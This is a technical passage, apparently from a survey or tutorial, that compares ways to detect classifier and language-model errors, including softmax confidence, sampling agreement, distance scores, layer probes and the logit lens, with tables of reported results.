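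MSP also overstates reliability. On 1,000 held-out images, the same classifier had an average MSP of 98.1% but an accuracy of 92.4%. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, wrong predictions had an average MSP of 86% on digits and 80% on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling, a calibration method covered later, can reduce the gap between average MSP and accuracy but barely changes the ranking of predictions.

The MSP becomes less reliable when inputs differ from the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to their digit classifier, and its average top probability was 91%. Kalita and Singh found that the MSP's average AUROC for the 14 CIFAR-10 networks fell from 0.920 on clean images to 0.835 across 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. On the noisy images, the networks' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points.

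Checking for flips also became useful on noisy images. A score based only on how predictions changed after slight blurring had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the logit margin, presumably because blurring removes some of the noise that caused the errors. Adding consistency scores to a model that used confidence scores raised its AUROC by 0.13 when its training data included labelled examples of the same corruption, but by only 0.009 when it was trained on clean images.

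Deliberate attacks can make a classifier more confident in its wrong predictions than in its right ones. Kalita and Singh showed this with image changes that were too small to notice but chosen to cause errors. On a mix of clean and attacked images, the MSP's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.32.

Rounding can also erase differences in confidence between predictions. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a class whose logit leads all others by about 17 or more gets a softmax probability of exactly 1. Jaeger and colleagues found that this lowered the AUROC of a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 from 0.949 to 0.859. Computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic largely solves the problem, and using the logit margin instead avoids it.

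The MSP can also miss unusual features, as the traffic-sign example showed. Shin and Kim (2026) describe this limitation geometrically in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, and it matters when signals are combined.

### Token probabilities in language models

The simplest signal from a language model is the probability of the answer token, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice question. This probability is a weak indicator of the answer's reliability once the model has reasoned in writing.

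An answer of several tokens has a probability for each. Their product is the probability of the whole sequence, but it penalizes length. Two tokens at 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, while six tokens at 0.9 each give 0.53. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean over the T tokens:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

The two answers then score 0.85 and 0.90, which reverses their order. But averaging can hide a low-probability token even when the answer's correctness depends on it. If a ten-token sentence contains a year with probability 0.3 and nine other tokens at 0.99, the sentence still scores 0.88. Both versions also measure the probability of a wording rather than of a claim, so an answer can score low when the model gives the claim a high probability but splits it among many wordings.

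P(True) avoids the problem of wording. The engineer shows the model the question and its proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and divides the probability of the token "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" gets 0.56 and "False" gets 0.14, the score is 0.56/0.70 = 0.8. This takes one more forward pass, because a language model processes existing text in a single pass and needs a separate pass only for each token it generates.

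Many commercial models return only text. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, describe BSDetector, a substitute for P(True). It asks the model whether its answer is correct and scores the reply 1 for "correct", 0.5 for "not sure" and 0 for "incorrect". It gives this score a weight of 0.3 and agreement with repeated samples a weight of 0.7.

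### Confidence stated in numbers or words

Stated confidence also requires access only to the model's text. The model writes a number after its answer, which takes only a few more tokens. A user can instead ask for several candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 1, for example 0.60 for Lyon, 0.25 for Marseille and 0.15 for none of these. The model then has to lower one answer's probability to raise another's, which may curb overconfidence.

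Phrases such as "I think" or "it is likely" are harder to use, because someone has to convert them into numbers. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether a model uses each phrase for a consistent level of confidence. For 13 models and 11 datasets, they measured confidence in a sentence by how often the model's repeated answers did not contradict it, then averaged the results for each phrase. These averages predicted confidence in new sentences with a mean error of 0.08 to 0.16 on the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets, depending on the model.

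The phrases also covered a narrow range of confidence. For most models, they ranked in a similar order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between datasets was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. So whether a model hedges seems more informative than which phrase it uses.

### Agreement among repeated answers

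Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with random sampling switched on, and see how often the answers agree. For multiple-choice questions, the score can be the share of samples that match the chosen option. For free text, we first have to group the answers by meaning. Suppose five samples are "Paris", "It's Paris", "Paris, France", "The city of Paris" and "Lyon". All five strings are different, but the first four mean the same thing, so they form one group and "Lyon" forms another.

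Semantic entropy is the entropy of these groups' shares of the answers. In Wang and Zhang's version, a smaller language model checks each pair of answers and groups them together if each implies the other. Here the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 0.50. Treating every string as a separate answer would give 1.61, the maximum for five samples.

With five samples, semantic entropy can take only seven values, so many questions get the same score. It also scores the question rather than a particular answer, so "Lyon" would get the same score as "Paris". SelfCheckGPT instead compares each sentence of the given answer with the samples and averages the estimated probability of contradiction. Neither method can detect an error that the model repeats in every sample.

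| Signal | Access needed | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token or sequence probability | Token probabilities | None |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One forward pass |
| Stated confidence | Text | One forward pass per extra token |
| Agreement among M samples | Text | M more answers, with one forward pass per token |
| Semantic entropy | Text | M more answers and up to M(M − 1) runs of a smaller model |

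### How the text-only signals compare

Wang and Zhang tested 24 text-only methods on four models from 2025: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They used 500 questions from each of four datasets. TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and CoQA (questions in a conversation) had open-ended questions, and GPT-5.1 marked the answers to these. TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, was multiple choice. Most methods that need repeated answers used five samples.

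The table gives averages over the models. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | AUROC, open-ended | Calibration error, open-ended | AUROC, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in words, one answer | 0.698 | 25.4 | 0.746 |
| One stated number, one answer | 0.722 | 23.5 | 0.758 |
| Probabilities for several candidates, one answer | 0.771 | 14.1 | 0.795 |
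| The same, averaged over five samples | 0.825 | 8.6 | 0.844 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 15.6 | 0.692 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.783 | 15.1 | Not tested |
| BSDetector | 0.776 | 17.3 | Not tested |
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 16.2 | 0.765 |
| T3 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.858 |

Prompting a model once for several candidate answers, each with a probability, ranked errors slightly better than semantic entropy, which needs five further answers. Repeating that prompt five times and averaging the probabilities within each group of equivalent answers gave the lowest calibration error in the comparison. SteerConf prompts the model to state its confidence with more or less caution and gives higher scores to stable replies. It ranked open-ended answers equally well but was less well calibrated.

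The gain from comparing candidate answers was largest where the model was weak. Qwen3-4B answered about 26% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and its single stated confidence had a calibration error of 64 points. Asking for probabilities over several candidates reduced the error to 20 points, and averaging five such responses reduced it to 8.

Averaging can also make calibration worse. GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of the CoQA questions correctly, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of only 1 point. Averaging over five samples raised the error to 11 points, probably because an occasional stray answer lowered the confidence in answers that were nearly always right. The model made only about 25 errors in 500 questions, so small differences in its AUROC on CoQA mean little.

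On multiple-choice questions, the best method was T3, in which the model argues for each option in turn before assigning probabilities. But the arguments can change the answer as well as the score. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 66% correctly with T3, compared with 78% when it answered directly.

The comparison covers only methods that work from text, so it leaves out P(True) and the token probabilities. An engineer with access to these signals should test them on the task at hand before resorting to repeated sampling.

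## Signals from internal activations

A network computes its activations while producing its output, so using them to assess its reliability requires no additional forward pass. It does require access to the inner layers, which most commercial language models do not offer, and a way to reduce thousands of numbers to a few useful ones. One can measure how far the activations lie from those of training examples, check whether different layers indicate the same class, or train a probe to predict from the activations whether the output is correct.

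### Distance from training examples

In the earlier traffic-sign example, one image had the feature vector (2, 1, 9). Its logits were ordinary, although the third feature had never exceeded 1 in training. A distance score can detect such an image. To compute the score, the engineer runs the training images through the frozen classifier, stores their feature vectors by class, and measures how far a new image's vector lies from those of the predicted class.

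Ordinary distance treats all features alike, even though some vary much more than others. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the new feature vector, μ is the average vector of the predicted class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary within a class, individually and together. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula divides each feature's deviation from the average by its standard deviation and then computes the ordinary distance. Engineers usually estimate one Σ from all classes together because a single class rarely has enough examples to estimate every entry. With 512 features, Σ has 262,144 entries.

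A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an input's activations to those of the closest training example of the predicted class. Using the k-th closest example instead makes the score less sensitive to a single odd example. Both versions require no assumption about the shape of the class.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed the trust score, which compares two such distances:

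trust score = (distance to the nearest example of any other class) / (distance to the nearest example of the predicted class)

A score below 1 means that a nearest-neighbour classifier would have chosen a different label. The method first drops the most isolated training examples in each class, so that a mislabelled one is less likely to serve as a neighbour.

A case with two features shows how the scores differ. Suppose the training images of the 30 limit have the feature vectors (−2, −0.5), (−2, 0.5), (2, −0.5) and (2, 0.5). Those of the 80 limit are the same except that the second feature is 4 higher. Within each class, the standard deviation is 2 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second. The classifier labels three new images as a 30 limit:

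| Image | Features | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0.5) | 1.8 | 1 | 3.2 |
| B | (2, 1.5) | 3.2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| C | (2, −3.5) | 7.1 | 3 | 2.3 |

A and B are equally far from their nearest neighbour, but B has the larger Mahalanobis distance because it deviates in the feature that hardly varies within the class. C is the least familiar image by either distance. Its trust score is still higher than B's, because the trust score measures how clearly an image belongs to one class rather than another, and C lies on the side away from the 80 limit.

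Finding errors among ordinary images depends more on the second property. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance in the last inner layer, using two networks trained on CIFAR-100. For detecting errors, its AUROC was 0.46 on VGG16, a convolutional network, compared with 0.87 for the MSP, and 0.72 on a vision transformer, compared with 0.90. But the detector was better than the MSP at distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from photographs of places on the transformer, with an AUROC of 0.97 compared with 0.84. It can miss errors because it measures the distance to the closest class, and an ordinary image near the border between two classes can be quite close to one of them. Distances used alone also fail on ImageNet.

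Jiang and colleagues reported that the trust score consistently beat the classifier's own confidence. They also proved that, under some assumptions about the data, a classifier with a high trust score on an example probably agrees with the best possible classifier. But Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* that ConfidNet had outperformed the trust score, and that searching for neighbours takes a lot of computation with large datasets and complex models. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) uses neighbours to adjust the classifier's confidence instead of replacing it. This seems better, since the classifier's output already contains much of what the trust score measures.

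### Agreement between layers

The early layers of an image classifier respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers respond to larger shapes. By the last few layers, the activations usually point to one class. To find out which class a layer points to, the engineer freezes the network and trains a small softmax classifier on that layer's activations:

pᵢ = softmax(Wᵢxᵢ + bᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the list of activations in layer i, and Wᵢ and bᵢ are the probe's weights and constants. This probe predicts the class of the image, whereas the probes described earlier predict whether the classifier is right. If the probes on the last few inner layers all predict an 80 limit but the network outputs a 30 limit, the late change is a warning that the output may be wrong, even if its probability is high.

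In *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2019) used this idea to build a self-assessment. They split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into 30,000 for the base classifier, 10,000 for the probes and the meta-model, and 10,000 for tuning, and kept the standard 10,000 test images for the final test. The base classifier, a ResNet, labelled 90.4% of the test images correctly, compared with a reported 92.5% for the same design trained on all 50,000 images.

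Seventeen probes, placed from the first layer to the output, each gave a score for all ten classes, so the meta-model received 170 numbers per image. These were sorted so that the class with the highest final score always came first. The meta-model could then learn a single pattern, such as a narrow lead for the top class in layer 16, and apply it whichever class was on top. Both logistic regression and gradient boosting were tried as the meta-model. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

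In a second experiment, they replaced 30% of the training labels with random wrong ones, to imitate careless labelling. This reduced accuracy to 77.4% on the test images, whose labels were still correct. They also repeated both tests with CIFAR-100 images mixed in. These belong to none of the ten classes, so every prediction for them is wrong. The table gives the AUROC.

| Score | Clean labels | 30% wrong labels | Clean, unfamiliar images added | 30% wrong, unfamiliar images added |
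|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Output only, logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Output only, boosted trees | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| All probes, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| All probes, boosted trees | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

With clean labels, the probes added nothing to the MSP. With noisy labels, they raised the AUROC by 0.14 over the MSP and by 0.08 over a meta-model that used only the output. The noisy test contained about 2,260 errors, so these gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

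With clean labels, the boosted trees relied mainly on the last layer's scores for the top two classes, much as a margin does. With noisy labels, they hardly used the last layer and relied instead on layers 12 to 16, especially layer 16. Chen and colleagues suggest that wrong labels damage the last layer most because training fits that layer directly to the labels.

With noisy labels and a threshold that accepted 70% of the correct predictions, 95% of the predictions accepted using the probes were correct, compared with 87% using the MSP. Adding the unfamiliar images lowered these figures to 71% and 54%.

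The probes learned from 10,000 images that the network had never seen, so some of the gain with noisy labels may come from the extra data rather than from the inner layers. The meta-model then trained on the same 10,000 images, where the probes probably scored better than they would on new images. This might be why logistic regression did worse on clean data with the probes than without them, a drop that Chen and colleagues could not explain. Adding a hidden layer to the probes helped them predict the class from early layers but did not improve the final score.

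### SelfChecker

SelfChecker, the system that Xiao and colleagues built, also asks which class each layer points to, but it estimates densities instead of training probes. For one feature, the estimate is

density(x) = (1/(mh)) × Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

where the xᵢ are the values for m training images of one class, K is a bell curve and h sets its width. In effect, the method places a small bell curve on every training example and adds them up. SelfChecker does this for every class in every layer, using many features at once. The class with the highest density at a new image's activations is the one that the layer points to. If at least half of the layers it consults disagree with the network's label, SelfChecker prepares an alarm.

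Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with a three-layer digit classifier. When the network labelled a handwritten 6 as a 1, its layers indicated 1, 6 and 6. Two of the three differed from the network's label, which would trigger an alarm. When it correctly labelled a 3, the layers indicated 3, 3 and 2, and the single mismatch would not trigger an alarm. The first case is an example of overthinking, in which a network reaches the right class in an inner layer but then outputs a wrong one.

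Not all layers help detect errors, so SelfChecker selects which layers to use for each predicted class. It tries every combination of layers on validation images (65,535 combinations for a 16-layer network) and keeps the one with the highest F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of errors caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of errors missed.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, a VGG-16 network misclassified 625 of 10,000 test images. Using all layers caught 209 of these errors with 230 false alarms (an F1 score of 39.3%), while using only the selected layers caught 317 with 329 false alarms (49.9%). The improvement held up on images not used to select the layers, which is important because choosing among so many combinations can cause overfitting.

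Before it raises an alarm, SelfChecker also estimates the most likely alternative label, and it does not raise the alarm if that label is the original one. This second check can also raise alarms that the first vote missed. For a ResNet-20 on the same dataset, it cut false alarms from 323 to 91, while the number of errors caught fell only from 402 to 376.

Over ten pairs of networks and datasets, SelfChecker caught 60.6% of the errors and gave false alarms on 2.0% of the correct predictions. ConfidNet caught 54.3% with 4.0% false alarms, but it had trained on the classifiers' own training images, on which they made few errors. The comparison did not include the MSP, which Xiao and colleagues dismissed because 75% of one network's wrong predictions had an MSP above 0.7. That shows overconfidence, but a higher threshold might still have separated many of those errors from the correct predictions.

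A rough comparison favours SelfChecker. On CIFAR-10, it caught 52% of a ResNet-20's errors and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the correct predictions. For Gogulapati's similarly accurate ResNet-18, an MSP threshold that caught 60% of the errors also rejected 6% of the correct predictions. The networks and thresholds differ, so only a direct test could show which method is better.

Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate SelfChecker in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*. The published files contained only one image classifier, a small network for CIFAR-10. For it, they got an F1 score of 72.6%, compared with the original 72.7%. SelfChecker caught slightly more errors than in the original and raised slightly more false alarms.

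They then tried it on 29 small networks that classify tables of numbers, such as bank customers' records. The density estimation crashed until they changed it. After the change, the average correlation between the method's alarms and actual errors was 0.33, where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. The method flagged every prediction of one network and missed all 33 errors of another. The 29 networks had only two to six layers, and Xiao and colleagues had warned that the method would be weaker on shallow networks.

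SelfChecker also used the most time and memory of the three tools that Pinconschi and colleagues compared. Preparing it for the CIFAR-10 network took 32 minutes and about 40 gigabytes of memory. In the original experiments, it took 35 milliseconds per image on average, and ConfidNet took about one millisecond.

### Comparing the whole pattern of layers

Capelli and colleagues replaced the majority vote with a comparison of the whole pattern. Their method, Multi-layer Analysis for Confidence Scoring (MACS), works in four steps:

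1. It compresses each layer's activations to a short list of numbers, because a large network can have more than a million activations.
2. It groups the compressed activations of the training images into clusters and records how often each class occurs in each cluster.
3. For a new image, it turns the cluster memberships in each layer into class probabilities and arranges these in a table with one column per layer.
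4. It compares this table with the typical table for the predicted class, built from training images that the network labelled correctly with high confidence. The score is the cosine similarity of the two tables, which is 1 when they have the same pattern.

This can distinguish cases that a vote treats alike. Some classes may normally resemble another class until a late layer, so a late change in those classes does not suggest an error.

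Yet on ordinary CIFAR-100 images, MACS was worse than the MSP at separating errors from correct predictions, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.87 on VGG16 and 0.87 against 0.90 on the vision transformer. At a threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions, MACS did slightly better, accepting 63% of VGG16's errors compared with 65% for the MSP.

MACS's main advantage was in detecting deliberate attacks. Two of the four attacks tested push the network into very confident errors. On VGG16, the MSP detected these with AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.50, while MACS reached 0.78 and 0.79. For the other two attacks, which stop just after the label changes, both scores reached at least 0.90. The inner layers helped most where something had distorted the output, as they did with Chen and colleagues' noisy labels.

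### Reading truth from hidden states

One can train a probe to predict whether a statement is true directly from a language model's hidden state. Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations, 2023) is a well-known early example. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes the method. The language model reads a true or false statement, and a small neural network with three hidden layers takes the resulting activations and outputs the probability that the statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell tried it on OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, training on five topics and testing on a sixth so that the probe could not succeed by learning facts about one topic.

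A probe that recognizes false statements given to a model may be worse at recognizing the model's own mistakes. The given statements can include falsehoods the model would never have produced, and these may be easier to recognize. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes, including a version of SAPLMA, on altered forms of the same statements and concluded that truthfulness representations rely on superficial resemblance. A probe that works on plain encyclopedic sentences may therefore fail when users phrase the same facts differently.

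Researchers still use the method. *LUMOS* (2026) adapts it to multiple-choice questions by joining the question to each option, scoring each combination and choosing the highest-scoring option as the answer.

### The logit lens

A hidden state can also be converted into something easier to interpret. The logit lens takes the matrix that turns a language model's final hidden state into logits and applies it to the hidden state of an earlier layer:

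p_ℓ = softmax(W h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ and W is the model's own output matrix. The result shows which token the model would rank highest if it stopped at that layer. Unlike the layer probes for images, this method needs no training.

Suppose a model gives two answers, each with a final probability of 0.85. At two earlier layers, the first answer's token had probabilities of 0.10 and 0.50, while the second's had 0.001 and 0.02, so the second answer became likely only in the final layers.

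In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested whether such differences predict correctness. They used six models from 2023 and 2024 and two sets of questions: 6,557 from TriviaQA, with a fifth held out for testing, and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, with 14,042 for training and 1,531 for testing. At each layer, they computed the entropy of the logit-lens probabilities and three measures of the token the model went on to choose: its rank, the negative logarithm of its probability, and whether it was among the most likely tokens that together make up 50, 90, 95 or 99% of the probability.

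Liu and colleagues then trained a random forest to predict from these numbers whether the answer was correct. The forest averages the predictions of 300 decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. For comparison, they also trained forests on the raw hidden states of single layers and reported the result for the best layer, and they prompted each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, either before or after it answered. The table gives the AUROC for each method, using the better of the two confidence prompts for each model.

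| Model | TriviaQA: prompt | TriviaQA: hidden states | TriviaQA: logit lens | MMLU: prompt | MMLU: hidden states | MMLU: logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.783 | 0.647 | 0.790 | 0.590 | 0.740 | 0.798 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.582 | 0.631 | 0.847 | 0.538 | 0.684 | 0.771 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.542 | 0.647 | 0.835 | 0.560 | 0.576 | 0.767 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.742 | 0.616 | 0.747 | 0.557 | 0.736 | 0.843 |
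| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.736 | 0.774 | 0.826 | 0.562 | 0.728 | 0.939 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.687 | 0.735 | 0.812 | 0.629 | 0.733 | 0.711 |

The logit lens did best in 11 of the 12 comparisons. But on TriviaQA, prompting nearly matched it for LLaMA 3 8B (0.783 against 0.790) and Gemma 2 9B (0.742 against 0.747), and neither difference was statistically significant. Prompting needs no labelled data, while the forests were trained on more than 5,000 marked answers. The models were also prompted for a single number, which was not the best method in Wang and Zhang's tests. However, LLaMA 3 8B did much better when prompted after answering, while Gemma 2 9B did much better when prompted before answering. On MMLU, neither prompt did much better than chance for most models.

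Liu and colleagues write that the hidden states did nearly as well as the logit lens, which is fair for accuracy at a single threshold, but the hidden states' average AUROC was lower by 0.13 on TriviaQA and by 0.11 on MMLU. The logit lens is computed from the hidden states, so this gap does not mean that they contain less information. Each split in a decision tree uses one number, which makes it hard for the tree to capture a direction spread over thousands of numbers. A linear probe might have done better. The logit-lens forests also received all layers at once, while each hidden-state forest received one.

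The 0.939 figure for Qwen 2.5 7B is worth checking because a program extracted the answer letters on MMLU and may have counted badly formatted answers as errors.

At the final layer, the logit lens gives the model's ordinary output probabilities, and the forests relied most on the entropy and token probability from that layer. The table therefore does not show whether activations add information beyond the output, which needs a separate test. Forests that used only the earlier layers beat forests that used only the final layer, but they also had many more input features.

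Two variations did not improve on the logit lens. The tuned lens, which first applies a learned correction to each layer's hidden state, performed about the same or slightly worse. The other variation measures how much each layer's feedforward part, which many researchers regard as a store of facts, changes the logit-lens probabilities. Its AUROC was between 0.715 and 0.768 on TriviaQA but at most 0.555 on MMLU.

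### Choosing the layer and the token

*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) notes that the most useful layer varies with the model and the task, so it tests SAPLMA on a middle, an upper-middle and the final layer. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, forests trained on raw hidden states performed better when the states came from later layers. Forests trained on logit-lens numbers from a single layer showed no such trend, and some early layers did about as well as late ones.

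Engineers usually try several layers and keep the best, which requires data outside the test set. *LUMOS* chooses the layer with the highest AUROC on a separate development set. If an engineer instead compared 32 equally good layers on the same 1,300 answers used for the final test, luck alone could inflate the best layer's AUROC by up to about 0.03. Using all layers avoids the choice, but it gives the meta-model more parameters to fit, and SelfChecker's results show that including poor layers can hurt performance.

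In most language models, the hidden state at each token depends only on the text up to and including that token, so a probe's score can reflect only that text. SAPLMA-style probes usually use the hidden state at the last token of a statement because it is the first to reflect the whole statement.

Liu and colleagues instead read the hidden state from which the model produces its first answer token. This allows a check before the model writes the rest of the answer. But that state depends only on the prompt, so a probe on it scores the question rather than a particular answer. The logit-lens numbers also depend on the chosen token, but they are the same for "New York" and "New Delhi" if both begin with the token "New". To judge a particular answer, the probe should read the hidden state at the answer's last token or later.

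### Paths from token to token

Some recent methods measure how the hidden state changes from one token to the next. In *Trust in One Round*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that the hidden states follow a smooth path when an answer is confident and a jagged one when it is uncertain. Their method, Structural Confidence, summarizes this path in 70 numbers. Six describe local changes, including the path's total length and average step size ‖h_t − h_{t−1}‖. Another 16 form a histogram of the distances between the hidden states of all pairs of tokens, and the remaining 48 measure how quickly the path fluctuates and how closely its points connect. Boosted decision trees use these numbers to estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

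The answers came from GPT-4o, which does not expose its hidden states. Yang and colleagues fed each question and answer into BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, and analysed BERT's hidden states instead. The 70 numbers measure how BERT processes the finished text, so they contain no information about GPT-4o's computation beyond what is already in the text.

The results were weak. The 70 numbers alone had an AUROC of 0.573 on FEVER (general factual claims), 0.460 on SciFact (scientific claims) and 0.543 on WikiBio (biographies). A sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, scored 0.682, 0.255 and 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.683, 0.335 and 0.686, so the 70 numbers added almost nothing on FEVER and WikiBio.

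On SciFact, the combination was still worse than guessing. An AUROC as low as 0.255 means the score was informative but ranked answers in the wrong order, since reversing it would give 0.745. The relationship between the embedding and correctness probably differed between the training and test data. The hypothesis about smooth paths could still hold for the hidden states of the model that writes the answer, but testing it requires an open-weight model, and Yang and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

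## Signals from the input and the context

The output and the activations both come from the classifier, but engineers can also measure properties of the input or collect information about the situation in which the classifier operates. Most of these input and context signals require no access to the network.

### Measured quality

A short program can compute an image's average brightness, estimate its blur from how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, or count the empty fields in a patient record. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, explains why a classifier may discard such information even though it helps to predict errors. Low resolution, for example, does not indicate which object an image shows, so it does not help the classifier choose a label, and training tends to remove such information. A separate model that estimates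 the uncertainty can still use it.

Quality alone is a fairly coarse signal. Suppose a fifth of the images are blurred, and a classifier gets 80% of these right, compared with 97% of the sharp ones. A score based only on blur would have an AUROC of about 0.73 for detecting errors. The blurred group contains most of the errors, but the 80% of blurred images that the classifier labels correctly get the same score as the 20% it gets wrong.

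The measurements can also be wrong. A brightness measure may rate a night scene as well lit because of one headlight, and a sensor that updates once a minute will miss the start of a shower. Missing fields are ambiguous, since a blank test result can mean the data got lost or a doctor saw no reason to order the test. Recording "unknown" as a separate value is safer than filling in an average, because the meta-model can then learn how often the classifier fails when the value is unknown.

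Serious image defects are often too rare to learn from, so engineers add artificial ones to the training images. Groß's group, for example, added each of nine defects at low, medium and high intensity. A meta-model trained this way may work less well on real fog or dirt than on the artificial kind.

### How surprising a text is

A language model's own probabilities can be used to measure how predictable a text input is. At each position in a prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The surprisal of a token is −log₂ of the probability the model assigned it, so a token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

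In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) tested whether such numbers can predict errors before the model answers. They had seven Llama and Qwen models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, classify phrases as literal or figurative. The five datasets covered idioms, metaphors and metonymy, in which a word stands for something related to it, as "Washington" does for the US government.

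They computed four measures for each token: its surprisal, the entropy of the probabilities at its position, a version of surprisal with a penalty for widely spread probabilities, and its influence on the next token:

influence(tᵢ) = log₂ P(tᵢ₊₁ | t₁ … tᵢ) − log₂ P(tᵢ₊₁ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

If "bucket" has a probability of 1/4 after "kicked the" but only 1/64 directly after "kicked", "the" has an influence of 4 bits. One forward pass gives all the probabilities needed.

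The meta-model received the mean and maximum of each measure over the sentence. A second version used more detailed features, such as the number of surprisal peaks within the phrase in question. The baselines were the average log probability of the tokens, the average top probability, and Oddballness, an anomaly score computed from the same probabilities. The table gives F1 scores in percent for detecting errors, with a small neural network as the meta-model.

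| Model | Idioms: best baseline | Idioms: sentence features | Idioms: phrase features | Metonymy: best baseline | Metonymy: sentence features | Metonymy: phrase features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.0 | 5.7 | 27.6 | 0.0 | 33.5 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 41.3 | 50.0 | 9.5 | 45.9 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0 | 27.0 | 42.6 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.2 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 72.2 | 61.0 | 61.6 |
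| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.3 | 84.8 | 81.9 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.8 |

The new features helped the larger models a lot and the smaller ones little or not at all. But F1 depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. A rule that flags every answer has an F1 of 2e / (1 + e), where e is the error rate. This rule would score 98.9 if the model were wrong 98% of the time, so the same score for the smallest model in the table doesn't show that the features detect anything. For a model that is wrong 20% of the time, the rule would score 33, about the same as the sentence features for Qwen2.5 14B on metonymy.

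A baseline score of 0 is equally hard to interpret, because it means that the meta-model caught no errors at its threshold, and it might have caught some at a lower one. When Mi and colleagues used logistic regression instead of the small network, the sentence features also scored 0 for Qwen2.5 14B on both tasks. The results suggest that the pattern of surprisal contains more information than its average, but an AUROC would measure the difference more clearly.

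With the small network, influence and entropy were the most useful measures. Removing influence lowered the score for Qwen2.5 14B on metonymy by 28 points. The penalized surprisal contributed least, since it largely repeats the other measures.

This signal is unavailable for commercial models that do not return probabilities for the prompt. The phrase features also need someone to mark the phrase beforehand. Surprisal can be misleadingly high or low, because a rare surname raises it without making a question harder, while a question based on a popular misconception may contain no surprising words.

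### A network that sees only the input

An engineer can also train a second network to find the properties of the input that go with errors, as Totakura and Chakraborty did with MetaErr. Their base classifier was a GoogLeNet, and their meta-model was a larger network, a ResNet-50. Once trained, MetaErr does not need the base classifier's output, so a system could avoid running a compute-heavy classifier on images that the classifier would probably get wrong.

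As explained earlier, some of the reported CIFAR-10 results are impossible. The same problem appears in the tests on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The table gives the accuracy on accepted images and its highest possible value, which is overall accuracy divided by coverage, both in percent.

| Dataset and coverage | MSP | MetaErr | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
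| CIFAR-100, 30% | 76.2 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 45.1 | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 70% | 32.2 | 33.1 | 33.1 |
| SVHN, 30% | 63.2 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| SVHN, 50% | 37.5 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| SVHN, 70% | 25.6 | 27.9 | 27.9 |

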